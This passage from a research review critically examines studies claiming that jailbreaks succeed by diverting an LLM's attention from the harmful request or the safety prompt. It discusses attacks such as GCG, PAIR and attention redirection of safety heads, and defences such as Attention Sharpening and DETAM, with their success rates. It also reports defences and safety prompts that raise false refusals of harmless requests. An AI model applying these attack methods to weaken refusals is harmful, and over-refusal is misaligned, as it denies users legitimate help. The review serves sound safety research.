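The researchers measured quality with AlpacaEval, a set of 805 ordinary instructions. GPT-4 compares each reply with one from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and the win rate is the percentage of comparisons the tested model wins.

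| Model | Win rate, no defence | Win rate, Attention Sharpening |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 79.50 | 78.14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.13 | 75.96 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 86.83 | 84.35 |
| Gemma2-9B | 87.14 | 84.41 |
| Mean | 83.15 | 80.72 |

Attention Sharpening halved the mean jailbreak success rate and lowered the win rate by 2.4 points, a trade-off similar to Token Highlighter's. SmoothLLM stopped more jailbreaks but reduced the mean win rate to 66.06. Attention Sharpening has the practical advantage of needing no extra model runs or memory.

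The small loss in win rate does not rule out that the jailbreaks failed because the defence impaired the model's abilities, rather than for a reason connected with safety. AlpacaEval's instructions are not jailbreaks, and a model with sharpened attention could handle a plain question well but still fail to follow a prompt that contains 60 tokens of gibberish or eight invented dialogues. Text-davinci-003 is also a weak baseline, so replies can get noticeably worse and still beat it.

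### Why success might have fallen

Hu and colleagues suggest two ways sharpened attention could stop a jailbreak. It may concentrate on the request, which would disrupt attention slipping and trigger a refusal. Or it may concentrate on the adversarial context, leaving the model with too little attention on the request to give a relevant harmful answer.

Only the refusal route supports their theory, which holds that attacks succeed because attention to the request falls. In the off-topic route, attention falls even further and the attack fails as a result. Allowing both routes makes a drop in success compatible with attention moving in either direction, as with Wang and colleagues' explanation of AutoDAN's weak result.

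The published success rates don't distinguish between the routes. Hu and colleagues used a classifier released with HarmBench, a benchmark for jailbreak attacks, which labels each reply safe or unsafe. It counts both refusals and rambling replies about something else as safe.

The choice of test prompts allows another explanation, unrelated to attention to the request. Every prompt in the test had already succeeded, so the success rate without a defence is 1.00. The rate would be much lower on newly generated attacks; the mean for GCG without a defence was 0.42 over the same four models. Because the test starts from 1.00, any disturbance to the model can only lower the rate. GCG's strings may be especially sensitive to such disturbances because the search fits them to one model's exact behaviour.

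Even running the model again without a defence might lower the rate. Hu and colleagues generated replies with the models' default settings, which sample randomly, so the same prompt can succeed once and fail the next time. Suppose half of an attack's prompts succeed 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time. A researcher who tries each prompt once and keeps the successes will keep mostly the reliable ones, but only 75% of the kept prompts will succeed on a second try, even without a defence. These numbers are invented, but Mistral-7B's rate under Attention Sharpening was also 0.75, so the size of the real effect matters for interpreting that result.

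A few controls would distinguish between these explanations. The simplest is to rerun the selected prompts without a defence and use the resulting rate as the baseline instead of 1.00.

Researchers could also sort the replies into harmful answers, refusals and everything else. Restoring attention to the request should turn harmful answers into refusals, while damaging the model or making it lose track of the request should produce replies that are neither. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026), one change to the internal processing of Qwen2.5 cut harmful answers from 43.4% to 35.9%, but refusals stayed at zero, so the remaining replies were neither. A different change, made to a Gemma model, cut harmful answers from 32.2% to 0.6% and raised refusals from 1.2% to 88.6%. If replies were labeled only safe or unsafe, both changes would count as improvements in safety.

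A test for general disturbance should compare sharpening with a change of similar size that would not be expected to increase attention to the request. Flattening attention with a temperature above 1 could serve as this comparison if the researchers choose a value that lowers the win rate as much as sharpening does. If flattening stopped as many jailbreaks as sharpening did, the benefit could not come from concentrating attention. The test would also need to measure each prompt's attention rate under the defence. If the defence works by increasing attention to the request, refusals should come mainly from the prompts whose rate rose.

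### Attacks that adapt to the defence

In one experiment, Hu and colleagues avoided selecting for successful prompts by rerunning the GCG search from the beginning with Attention Sharpening on, so the attack could adapt to the defended model. The mean success rate was 0.42 without the defence, 0.34 with it at a temperature of 0.4, and 0.23 at 0.2.

This is better evidence that the defence makes GCG less effective, though the gain at the milder setting is only 8 percentage points. The effect also varies by model. At the lower temperature, success on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.63 to 0.11, which accounts for about two thirds of the fall in the mean. On Llama3.1-8B, where the attack already rarely worked, the rate fell from 0.11 to 0.09.

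GCG's success rate can fall even if the model hasn't become better at refusing. GCG revises its string using gradients, which estimate how a small change to the input would affect the output. When the softmax puts almost all its weight on a few tokens, the gradients that pass through the other weights can shrink towards zero. GCG then has less information to guide its search and may miss strings that would have worked. Repeating the experiment with an attack that doesn't need gradients, such as PAIR, would show how much of the improvement remains.

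### Raising attention to the request directly

DETAM, which appeared in April 2025, three months before *Attention Slipping*, is the closest to an independent replication of the intervention. It tests the idea more directly because it raises attention to the request itself. Li and colleagues use a language model to find the words that express what the user really wants. They then increase attention to those words, but only in the heads whose attention differed most between refused and successful jailbreaks, and only for the first few output tokens, where refusals usually begin.

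The size of the boost is a little unclear. The published formula multiplies entries of the attention mask, a table that stops tokens from attending to later ones. Those entries are normally zero for every token a head can read, so multiplying them by five would have no effect. The surrounding text describes an increase in the attention weights, so presumably the code multiplies those instead. A request with 0.1 of a head's attention would then have about 0.36 after a fivefold boost.

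The results were much stronger than those of Attention Sharpening. Across five attacks on Llama-2-7B, the mean success rate, measured by keyword matching, fell from 46.0% to 1.2%. On Vicuna-13B, a model tuned from Llama 2 without a particular focus on safety, it fell from 81.8% to 4.0%.

Keyword matching counts off-topic or incoherent text as a successful attack, and this weakness helps to separate the two routes. When Li and colleagues changed too many heads, the replies became nonsense and the measured success rate rose. A rate of 1.2% therefore means that almost every reply contained a refusal phrase, so DETAM did produce refusals. Hu and colleagues' judge can't establish this for Attention Sharpening.

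Li and colleagues also tried boosting the request in randomly chosen heads. On Llama-3-8B, one attack succeeded 96% of the time without a defence, 22% with random heads and 4% with the heads they had selected on Llama-2-7B. The choice of heads clearly mattered, but random heads still lowered the success rate by 74 percentage points, compared with 92 for the selected heads. Either attention to the request matters in a wide range of heads, or altering attention greatly reduces the attack's success whichever part of the prompt is boosted. Boosting an unrelated part of the prompt in the same heads would help distinguish these explanations.

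Even if jailbreaks work by lowering attention to the request, boosting that attention may do more than undo their effect. The defence raised Llama-2-7B's false refusals on XSTest, a set of safe questions that look dangerous, from 32.0% to 66.4%. Those questions contain no adversarial context, so there was no lost attention to restore. Putting extra weight on alarming words seems to make the model refuse more in general, though its refusal rate on another set of harmless requests fell from 92.3% to 85.7%. A strong enough push towards refusal could stop a jailbreak even if it had not worked by lowering attention. A closer test of the causal claim would raise each head's attention only until the attention rate returned to 1.

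Other defences reach similar results by changing the output of attention heads. Arai, Shibahara and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Defense in LLM via Attention Head Analysis and Selective Intervention*, shifted the output of selected heads towards the output associated with refusal, and cut the mean success rate of attacks on Llama-2-7B from 39.3% to 1.1%. Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AttentionSwitch*, trained a small add-on that scales the output of selected heads up or down without altering those heads' attention weights. With only 30 training prompts, it raised the share of attacks that OpenChat-3.5 rejected from 43.2% to 91.6%. Changing one head's output can still affect attention in later layers, so these results don't rule out a role for attention. But they mean that researchers can stop most jailbreaks without directly restoring attention to the request, and that a defence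 that works by changing attention is weak evidence that lost attention was the original cause.

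## Attention to harmful words in prompts and in reasoning (2024 to 2026)

Hu and colleagues treated the harmful request as a single stretch of text, although most of its words are harmless on their own. Two other studies measured attention to individual words. *Feint and Attack* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2024) studied ordinary chat models. *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studied reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Both found that harmful words in the prompt receive less attention when a jailbreak succeeds. The second study also found that harmful words in the model's own reasoning receive more attention when a jailbreak succeeds.

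### Verbs and nouns in Llama-2

Pu and colleagues first colour each word in a few prompts by how much attention Llama-2-7B-chat gives it, averaged over all layers. In a failed jailbreak, the attention stays on the words naming the harmful act, while in a successful one it moves to a harmless phrase about improving some code. They infer that a jailbreak may succeed because it draws the model's attention away from sensitive words.

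The pictures compare one failed jailbreak with one successful one. The researchers chose both as illustrations, and the two prompts differ in much more than whether they worked. The pictures are a reasonable source for a hypothesis, but they can't show how often it holds.

To go beyond the pictures, Pu and colleagues define three metrics. The main one is the average attention weight on a sensitive word:

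$$\text{intensity} = \frac{1}{P\,T\,L\,H\,|S|}\sum_{p,t,l,h}\;\sum_{i \in S}\alpha^{(p)}_{t,l,h,i}$$

Here $P$ is the number of prompts, $T$ the number of output steps, $L$ the number of layers, $H$ the number of heads per layer, and $S$ the set of sensitive words. The second metric is the share of attention on the input rather than on the reply written so far. The third is entropy, $-\sum_i \theta_i \log \theta_i$, where $\theta_i$ is the weight on token $i$. Entropy is zero when a head puts all its weight on one token and rises as the weight spreads out.

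The word "sensitive" is misleading, because Pu and colleagues define sensitive words as verbs and nouns, which include "improve" and "code." If $S$ covers the whole prompt, attention that moves from the harmful act to the code still counts as attention to sensitive words. Elsewhere they take the sensitive words only from the original request, which makes more sense, but it isn't clear which set they used for the published averages.

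*From Detection to Refusal* (2026) uses a stricter method, looking for attention heads that react to a harmful word while the surrounding context stays the same. This keeps ordinary verbs and nouns, and most differences in length, from influencing the result.

### Averages for five attacks

The IJCAI conference version of *Feint and Attack* (2025) compares five attacks on two Llama-2 models. All five disguise the request in readable text.

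| Attack | Intensity, 7B | Success, 7B: keywords / GPT-4 | Intensity, 13B | Success, 13B: keywords / GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.0096 | 28% / 12% | 0.0092 | 31% / 15% |
| TAP | 0.0089 | 30% / 23% | 0.0091 | 35% / 29% |
| DeepInception | 0.0087 | 69% / 28% | 0.0085 | 63% / 27% |
| ReNeLLM | 0.0070 | 71% / 43% | 0.0072 | 69% / 67% |
| BaitAttack | 0.0053 | 72% / 65% | 0.0048 | 88% / 86% |

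Pu and colleagues don't report a correlation coefficient, but one can be calculated from their table. With GPT-4 as the judge, the correlation between intensity and success is −0.99 for the 7B model and −0.95 for the 13B model. With keyword matching, the correlations are −0.74 and −0.91, respectively. They say the requests come from AdvBench but don't say how many prompts each average covers. Their main experiments used 50.

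Even a correlation of −0.99 means little here, because it is calculated from only five averages. The averages could correlate perfectly even if successful and failed prompts received exactly the same attention within each attack. For example, one attack might succeed 20% of the time with an intensity of 0.009 for every prompt, and another 70% of the time with an intensity of 0.005 for every prompt. Comparing successes with failures within each attack would show whether their attention differs, but neither version of the study does this.

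Longer prompts could produce the same pattern by diluting attention. BaitAttack's intensity on the 7B model is 55% of PAIR's. Prompts 1.8 times as long would explain this difference without any change in how the model treats harmful words. Comparing the two attacks' prompt lengths would show whether this happened.

The same attack can also succeed much more often on one model than on another without a matching difference in attention. ReNeLLM's intensity was almost identical on the two models, but GPT-4 classified 43% of the attack's attempts as successful on the smaller model and 67% on the larger.

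Length affects the other two metrics as well. The input received about half of the attention for plain harmful requests and more than 80% for jailbreak prompts, which Pu and colleagues take to mean that a refusal depends less on the input. But if every token received equal attention, a 15-token request would receive half of the total once the reply reached 15 tokens, while a 120-token prompt would still receive 80% when the reply reached 30 tokens.

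Entropy averaged less than 0.25 for plain harmful requests and more than 0.33 for jailbreaks. Its maximum is $\log N$ for $N$ tokens, so it can be higher for longer prompts. The values are surprisingly low, since a head that attended evenly to 100 tokens would have an entropy of 4.6 (using natural logarithms). Unless the researchers rescaled the values, most heads must have put nearly all their weight on very few tokens, probably including the attention sink. Changes in the sink's share of attention could then account for most of the difference between the two kinds of prompt.

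### Harmful words in a model's reasoning

Lin and colleagues compared successful jailbreak attempts with failed ones. They built 100 attempts from AdvBench requests, using role-play, fictional scenarios and reasoning-based techniques, and gave them to Qwen3-8B. People read the replies and judged that 42 attempts had succeeded and 58 had failed.

For each attempt, the researchers calculated two attention proportions:

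$$AP_p = \frac{\text{attention to harmful words in the prompt}}{\text{attention to all words in the prompt}}$$

$$AP_r = \frac{\text{attention to harmful words in the reasoning}}{\text{attention to all words in the reasoning}}$$

The measure averages attention from the final answer's tokens to harmful words over all layers and heads. A word list and a language model identify the harmful words. This is closer to the intended meaning of "harmful words" than counting every verb and noun, though the list includes words with innocent uses, such as "cut", "jump" and "tank".

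Successful attempts mostly had a low $AP_p$ and a moderate to high $AP_r$. In Lin and colleagues' example pair, the failed attempt had an $AP_p$ of 4.3% and an $AP_r$ of 0.7%, while the successful one had an $AP_p$ of 2.7% and an $AP_r$ of 6.8%. They report the same pattern in Qwen3-1.7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

It is hard to tell how well the two proportions separate the groups. Lin and colleagues write that the groups "can be well separated", but their evidence is a scatter plot for each model. They also fitted a linear classifier to the 100 attempts, but they did not report its accuracy or test the separation on held-out attempts. To show good separation, the accuracy would need to be well above 58%, which a classifier could reach by predicting failure every time.

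A straight line in two dimensions has few parameters, so it is unlikely to fit much noise in 100 points. The bigger risk, as with DETAM's comparison, is that the line separates the attack techniques rather than the outcomes. A held-out test should therefore leave out one whole technique at a time.

With separate denominators, longer reasoning does not dilute $AP_p$. Extra text in the prompt still does, and the attention sink may too. Lin and colleagues try to avoid the sink by leaving out the first output token. But the sink is a token that receives attention, and their correction removes only one of the tokens that attend to it. If the first input token counts as part of the prompt, the sink still lowers $AP_p$.

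A simple baseline would predict success using only the fractions of words in the prompt and in the reasoning that are harmful. A disguised request contains fewer openly harmful words, which lowers $AP_p$ even if the model spreads its attention evenly. If these fractions predict success as well as the attention proportions do, the attention measurements add nothing.

### Attention that moves to the reasoning

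In reasoning models, attention to harmful words fell in one place and rose in another, and the total may have increased. These results don't fit well with the simple account that a jailbreak works because the model attends less to the harm and so fails to refuse.

Finding the total requires weighting each proportion by the attention that the prompt or the reasoning receives as a whole. If the answer's tokens split their attention equally between prompt and reasoning, harmful words receive 2.5% of it in the failed example and 4.75% in the successful one. If the split is the same in both examples, the total is higher in the successful one unless the prompt receives more than about 79% of the attention. A share that large seems unlikely, since Lin and colleagues cite earlier findings that reasoning models attend more to their reasoning than to the prompt.

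This calculation covers one pair of attempts, but anyone with the data could repeat it for all 100. If the total usually rises, the simple account needs a narrower form, in which harmful words trigger refusals only when the model reads them in the prompt. Lin and colleagues make a similar argument, that weaker harmful intent in the prompt lets the model develop unsafe ideas step by step in its reasoning.

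### When the outcome produces the measurement

The high $AP_r$ may be a result of the jailbreak's success. A model that has started to carry out a harmful request plans the task in its reasoning, so the reasoning contains more harmful words to attend to when the model writes its answer. A model that will refuse may mention the harmful act only once or twice.

If every word received equal attention, $AP_r$ would be the fraction of the reasoning that consists of harmful words. Seven harmful words in 1,000 would give 0.7%, and 68 would give 6.8%, the two values in Lin and colleagues' example. The difference between the two values could therefore come entirely from how many harmful words the model wrote. Lin and colleagues partly acknowledge this, writing that a model pursuing a malicious goal must keep referring to harmful words, so attention to them "naturally increases".

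One way to remove the effect of the word count is to divide by it:

$$\text{relative attention} = \frac{AP_r}{n_{harm}/n_{all}}$$

Here $n_{harm}$ is the number of harmful words in the reasoning and $n_{all}$ is the total number of words. A value of 1 means a harmful word receives as much attention as an average word. If relative attention were the same in successes and failures, the higher $AP_r$ would only show that successful jailbreaks produce more harmful reasoning.

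Reverse causation can affect attention to the prompt too. Lin and colleagues average attention over the whole answer except its first token, and Pu and colleagues average it over the steps of the reply. To write a short refusal that names the forbidden act, a model may need to attend to the prompt's words for that act, while a long, compliant answer draws on its own earlier sentences and the details of the task. In both studies, then, the model's refusal or compliance influences the attention that is supposed to explain it.

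*Attention Slipping* avoids much of this problem because it measures attention at the first output token. For a reasoning model, the first token of the answer would still be too late, because the reasoning has already partly settled whether the model refuses. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that refusal varies much less once researchers fix a particular reasoning text. Attention measured at the end of the prompt, before the reasoning begins, cannot be affected by anything the model writes later. If it still predicted jailbreak success among prompts of similar length and wording, reverse causation from the reply could not explain the result.

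### Attention during long reasoning

Zhao and colleagues measured how attention changes across reasoning lengths of about 1,000 to 4,000 tokens, but did not compare successful and failed jailbreaks. They used a puzzle as the harmless comparison text. Attention to the harmful request, relative to the puzzle, fell most in layers 15 to 35 of the model's 40, and some heads showed the drop much more clearly than others. Averaging over all layers and heads, as the two word-level studies did, would obscure these differences.

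The reasoning in that experiment was about the puzzle, so it presumably contained few harmful words. In Lin and colleagues' successful attempts, the reasoning contained harmful words, which the model attended to when it wrote its answer. Attention to the harmful part of the prompt can therefore fall whether the model is reasoning about something else or working on the harmful task, and the fall alone doesn't show which is happening.

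Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?*, plot attention to the whole input and find that it shrinks as the reasoning lengthens. Dilution would cause this for any input, harmful or not, and the plot doesn't show how much attention the safety-related parts receive. In their abstract, they call dilution "the root cause" of weaker safety under long reasoning, but in their conclusion they call it "a possible mechanism", which fits the evidence better.

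*LongGuard* (2026) controlled better for length in a study of safety classifiers, models that label text as safe or unsafe. As harmless filler lengthened the input from about 250 to 32,000 tokens, attention to the unsafe text fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1 in six classifiers. When the added text instead repeated the unsafe passage, attention to unsafe text was higher at 32,000 tokens than at 250, so length alone did not cause the drop.

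The fall was also much smaller than it would have been if attention were spread evenly over all tokens, in which case an input 128 times as long would cut the unsafe text's share by a factor of 128. The classifiers evidently kept giving the unsafe text more attention per token than the filler, but this may not carry over to chat models, which are not trained specifically to find unsafe text.

Measuring attention to harmful words may also miss some of the attention that matters for refusal. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) found that certain heads attended strongly to an empty reasoning section when the model received a harmful request with reasoning switched off. The paper links these heads to refusal, but neither $AP_p$ nor $AP_r$ would capture a change in this attention because the empty section contains no harmful words.

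Gradual dilution also has trouble explaining a sudden change. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) describes an abrupt drop in a model's internal refusal signal at the end of its reasoning. The closing tokens are nearly the same every time, but the drop occurs only for harmful requests. Adding a few tokens to a long stretch of reasoning should barely dilute attention to earlier text, unless the new tokens attract unusually high attention scores. The study infers that certain heads attend to specific earlier text at that point. Its scores measure how far each head's output pushes towards refusal or compliance, so they identify the heads involved but not the words those heads attend to.

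## Removing, redirecting and strengthening attention to the safety prompt

Srivastava and Panda intervened on attention to the system prompt, whereas most of the evidence so far concerns attention to the harmful request. Removing the heads that attended most to the system prompt had almost no effect on refusals, but drawing attention away from the prompt made two of three models comply with many requests.

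### The Safety Attention Score

To choose which heads to remove, Srivastava and Panda calculated a Safety Attention Score for every head:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{i \in O}\;\sum_{j \in S}\alpha_{i,j}$$

Here $O$ is the set of output tokens, $S$ is the set of system-prompt tokens, and $\alpha_{i,j}$ is the attention weight from output token $i$ to token $j$. The score is the share of a head's attention that goes to the system prompt, averaged over the output tokens. A head that attended only to the system prompt would score 1.

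They averaged the scores over 200 harmful requests from HarmBench. The highest average was 0.59 in Llama-3-8B, 0.74 in Mistral-7B and 0.79 in Gemma-2-9B. They call the top 20 heads in each model "safety-critical", but the formula contains nothing specific to safety. A head that attends to the start of every input would score just as high if the system prompt were about cooking. The score also doesn't measure how the head affects the reply.

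Another reason for doubt is that nine of the top 20 heads in Llama-3-8B are in the first layer, where each token's vector doesn't yet contain anything from the tokens around it. A head there can respond to single words and their positions, but not to the meaning of an instruction.

Attention sinks may explain why so many top heads are in that layer. Sinks are weak or absent in the bottom two layers, and in higher layers they leave little attention for the rest of the system prompt. This explanation works only if the counted positions exclude the sink. The published definition seems to include it, because it starts counting at position 1, but the published scores look too low for that. If sinks are as strong in Llama-3-8B as Barbero and colleagues found them to be in Llama 3.1 8B, counting the sink would have given more than 400 heads a score of at least 0.8, but the highest published score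 was 0.59. The sink therefore probably did not inflate these scores, though it may still have determined which heads scored highest.

### Removal and redirection

Srivastava and Panda set the output of the top 5, 10, 15 or 20 heads to zero and gave each model 50 harmful requests without a jailbreak. Before the ablation, Mistral-7B refused 39 of them, Llama-3-8B refused 49 and Gemma-2-9B refused all 50. Zeroing 20 heads turned one refusal into compliance in Mistral-7B, one in Llama-3-8B and none in Gemma-2-9B. Zeroing five heads gave the same counts, and zeroing 20 randomly chosen other heads turned no refusals into compliance.

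In a separate experiment, redirecting attention in the layers that held many of the top heads flipped 36% of 200 requests on Mistral-7B, 30% on Llama-3-8B and 1% on Gemma-2-9B.

The difference between ablation and redirection in Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B is too large to be due to chance. Although the samples are small, the 95% confidence intervals for the flip rate end at about 13% and 11% after ablation and start at 29.5% and 23.8% after redirection.

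Apart from the kind of intervention, the two experiments still differ in the number of heads covered and in the requests used. The ablation covered 20 heads, while the redirection covered whole layers, which have 32 heads each in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Some of the 200 requests included extra context, while none of the 50 did.

Keyword matching could also widen the gap. After the ablation, it could miss replies that apologise and then comply, and after redirection it could count nonsense as compliance. But at least some of the flips are genuine, because the paper's sample replies show real compliance.

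Srivastava and Panda conclude that safety depends on where these heads attend, not on whether they are present. They argue that the rest of the model compensates for a head that contributes nothing, but a redirected head still contributes output based on the wrong tokens. Because the model has "no mechanism to verify that a head attended to the correct positions", later layers treat that output as if it came from the safety instructions.

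If redirected heads do harm by passing on misleading information, zeroing them during the attack should restore refusals, since the model refuses well without them. If refusals did not return, the attack would have to work through something else. This would be easy to check, but Srivastava and Panda only ran ablations without an attack, though they write that zeroing the top head would have produced a refusal in their main Mistral-7B example.

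### Self-repair

Other research supports the idea that a model can make up for a missing head. In self-repair, later components change their output and so replace part of what a removed component contributed. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they ablated one attention layer, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so might encourage it to develop backups.

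*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured self-repair for single heads. Suppose a head raises the score of the correct next token by 2. If nothing else changed, removing the head would lower the score by 2. If the score falls by only 0.5, later components have made up the other 1.5. Self-repair occurred for many heads in the later layers of Pythia-1B, a small open model, and also appeared in models of other sizes and families, but it was usually incomplete.

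This can happen when some heads normally counteract others. *Copy Suppression* (2023) examined a model in which three heads copy a person's name into the output, while other heads reduce the score of names that the model is already about to produce. Without the three copying heads, the suppressing heads had less to suppress. Two of the suppressing heads accounted for 39% of the repair, and other heads compensated by a different mechanism.

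None of these studies concerns refusal. Srivastava and Panda inferred self-repair because refusals survived the ablation, but they did not measure it. Refusals could also survive because other heads already carried enough information from the system prompt, or because the ablated heads never mattered. Measuring how much each later component pushes towards refusal before and after the ablation would distinguish self-repair from these alternatives, since only self-repair would make later components push harder.

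Self-repair also doesn't fully explain why redirecting attention does more damage than removing it. The suppressing heads respond to a missing signal, and a head that attends elsewhere stops sending that signal just as a zeroed head does, so redirection should trigger similar repair. Redirection can do more damage only if the head's new output interferes with refusal, and nobody has tested whether it does.

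### Other explanations for the contrast

The ablated heads make up 2% of the heads in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B and 3% in Gemma-2-9B. Hundreds of other heads may also attend to the system prompt, and some with lower scores may affect the reply more. Ranking heads by how much their removal changes the chance of refusal would better identify the ones that matter.

Zeroing is a crude form of ablation, because a head's output is rarely zero in normal use. The problem here is that a zeroed head differs from a redirected one in two ways: it no longer attends to the system prompt, and it no longer contributes anything. This is separate from critics' usual objection that zeroing does too much damage.

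A method from *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of how models handle corrupted inputs, would help separate the two. It leaves a head active but makes it attend equally to every token available to it. If refusal depends on where heads attend, then on inputs without jailbreak text, spreading attention evenly should break more refusals than zeroing the heads does.

As with AttnGCG, the jailbreak text could also act in other ways to weaken the model's trained tendency to refuse, with the Safety Attention Score falling as a side effect.

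The most useful missing control is a system prompt of the same length with no safety content. If the attack succeeded just as often with that prompt in place, lost attention to safety instructions could not explain its success. The control also matters for the ablation, because if a model refuses nearly every plain harmful request without any safety prompt, zeroing the heads that attend to the prompt can't reveal much.

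Published results suggest that this concern applies to some models more than others. In *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) gave harmful requests to eight chat models with and without a safety prompt. Without one, Llama-2-Chat complied with none of the 100 requests that the researchers generated for the study, while Mistral-7B v0.1, the same version that Srivastava and Panda ablated, complied with 65%. The table shows compliance with and without Meta's standard Llama 2 safety prompt, as judged by a safety classifier.

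| Requests | Mistral-7B v0.1, no prompt | Mistral-7B v0.1, safety prompt | Mean of 8 models, no prompt | Mean of 8 models, safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated for the study | 65% | 20% | 37.0% | 5.4% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 77% | 31% | 46.9% | 9.8% |
| AdvBench | 86% | 62% | 49.4% | 10.3% |
| AdvBench with GCG | 88% | 66% | 54.1% | 13.3% |

Removing the safety prompt from Mistral-7B made a large difference, while removing 20 heads that attended to it flipped one refusal. The two studies used different requests and possibly different safety prompts, but the gap suggests that most of the prompt's influence on this model doesn't depend on those 20 heads. For Llama-3-8B, the ablation may mainly show that the model refuses without help from the prompt.

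The last row is weak evidence that a safety prompt stops jailbreaks, because the GCG strings raised mean compliance without a safety prompt by only 4.7 points. Nearly all of the prompt's benefit in that row also appears with plain requests. Zheng and colleagues also reused strings that the search had produced on Llama-2-Chat, without letting it adapt to the safety prompt. When Wang and colleagues ran the search with the prompt in place, GCG still succeeded on Llama-2-Chat-7B for 46% of requests.

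### Attention loss and compliance across models

Gemma-2-9B doesn't fit the prediction that larger losses of attention to the safety prompt cause more compliance. Redirection reduced its Safety Attention Score by 45.8% on average in the targeted layers, and by as much as 80.1% on a single request, yet it complied with only two of 200 requests. Srivastava and Panda suggest that Gemma resists because its top heads are spread over 14 layers, which leaves enough attention to the system prompt elsewhere. But Mistral-7B's top heads are spread over 12 layers, and it was the easiest model to jailbreak. Srivastava and Panda acknowledge that three models are not enough to test this explanation, since they also differ in training data and safety training.

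They also tried five versions of the attack on ten requests per model:

| Version | Llama-3-8B: score drop, flips | Mistral-7B: score drop, flips | Gemma-2-9B: score drop, flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9%, 0 | 78.1%, 5 | 69.5%, 2 |
| 2 | 63.2%, 3 | 82.5%, 4 | 52.0%, 0 |
| 3 | 61.0%, 3 | 80.5%, 5 | 54.5%, 0 |
| 4 | 16.5%, 0 | 42.3%, 4 | 43.8%, 0 |
| 5 | 43.9%, 0 | 50.8%, 4 | 50.3%, 0 |

In Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, only the versions with the largest drops in attention to the system prompt produced any flips, as the attention account predicts. In Mistral-7B, drops of 42.3% and 82.5% both came with four flips. Version 4 was not designed to lower attention to the system prompt. Srivastava and Panda write that it did worse than the attention-based versions on every model, but on Mistral-7B it tied with version 2, which they chose for the main experiment. With ten requests per cell, a difference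 of one or two flips means little, so the table is only weak evidence for or against the attention account.

The best evidence for the attention account comes from comparing requests within one model, because differences between models can't explain the results. In the main experiment on Llama-3-8B, all 60 requests that flipped had score drops above 55%, and the flip rate rose sharply once the drop passed 70%.

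However, whether the model complies or refuses may partly determine the score, as in the studies of harmful words, because the score is an average over the whole reply and compliant replies are often longer than refusals. Calculating the score only at the first output token would remove this problem.

### How a safety prompt changes internal representations

An attention share measures how much a model attends to the safety prompt, but not how the prompt affects the model. Zheng and colleagues studied this effect by comparing activations. They considered whether a safety prompt helps the model recognise harmful requests or makes it more likely to refuse requests it already recognises as harmful.

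They generated 100 pairs of "how to" questions, one harmful and one harmless, that used the same verb and were similar in length. This reduces the risk that wording or length separates the two groups. For each question, they recorded the top-layer activations of the last input token, with and without each of three safety prompts, and projected these activations onto the two directions in which they varied most.

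Activations for harmful and harmless questions were already largely separate without a safety prompt, and adding one did not noticeably increase the separation. All three prompts moved the activations for both kinds of question in similar directions, towards a region where the model refused more often. Zheng and colleagues conclude that safety prompts make models more likely to refuse in general, which fits the rise in false refusals. Llama-2-Chat refused 4% of the harmless questions without a safety prompt and 21% with Meta's standard one.

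A safety prompt might still improve recognition in finer ways that a projection onto two directions doesn't capture. Zheng and colleagues checked some further directions and found no clear improvement there either.

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2026), in *The Safety Operator*, describe the shift with a single number. For a given request, let $a_{clean}$ be the activation vector at the last input token without the safety instruction, just before it enters a layer's feed-forward part, and $a_{safe}$ the same vector with the instruction. Their measure is

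$$\lambda = \frac{a_{safe} \cdot a_{clean}}{\lVert a_{clean} \rVert^2}$$

If the instruction makes the vector 20% longer without changing its direction, $\lambda$ is 1.2. If the instruction has no effect, $\lambda$ is 1, but $\lambda$ is also 1 when the instruction adds only a change at right angles to the original vector. Dherin and colleagues report that the original and changed vectors stay closely aligned in practice.

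The measure was tested by training versions of a safety instruction to raise $\lambda$ on harmful requests and keep it near 1 on harmless ones. In Gemma 3 1B, some versions reduced both compliance with harmful requests and refusals of harmless ones compared with the original instruction. The best version reduced them by 3.9 and 4.0 percentage points, respectively. Training to raise $\lambda$ with little constraint on its value for harmless requests cut compliance with harmful requests below 2%, but the model then refused more than half of the harmless ones.

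These were plain harmful requests without jailbreaks, and the researchers did not measure attention. Still, $\lambda$ could help test the attention claim if a researcher kept a jailbreak in place and compared the model's activations with and without the safety prompt. If jailbreaks succeed by cutting the model off from its safety instructions, $\lambda$ should move towards 1 when they succeed. If the prompt changes the activations as much as it does without a jailbreak, it still has an effect despite its smaller share of attention.

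Researchers can also strengthen the shift a safety prompt causes in a model's activations without directly changing attention weights. *Self-Guard* (2026) calculates the average shift for a reasoning model on harmful requests, then adds a multiple of it while the model runs. If the model then refused more often, that would not show that it had been attending too little to the prompt.

### System prompts in long conversations

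The influence of a system prompt can fade without any attack. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* describes an experiment in which two copies of a chatbot with different system prompts talked to each other for eight rounds. At each round, the researchers swapped in a test question and used a short program to score whether the answer still followed the system prompt. Across 200 conversations, Llama-2-Chat-70B followed its own system prompt less as the rounds went on and gradually began to follow the other chatbot's.

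The evidence that attention causes this drift is thin. The researchers measured the drift in the 70B model but plotted attention for a single head of Llama-2 7B, over 12 conversations. The chatbot also picked up its partner's instructions, so it may have been imitating the recent text. If so, it would have drifted even with steady attention to its own system prompt.

The system prompts asked the model to do things like answer in French or play a character. Nothing in Llama 2's training generally favours French over English, so answering in French depends heavily on the prompt. Safety training also supports refusal, so refusal may survive a loss of attention to the prompt that makes the model stop answering in French.

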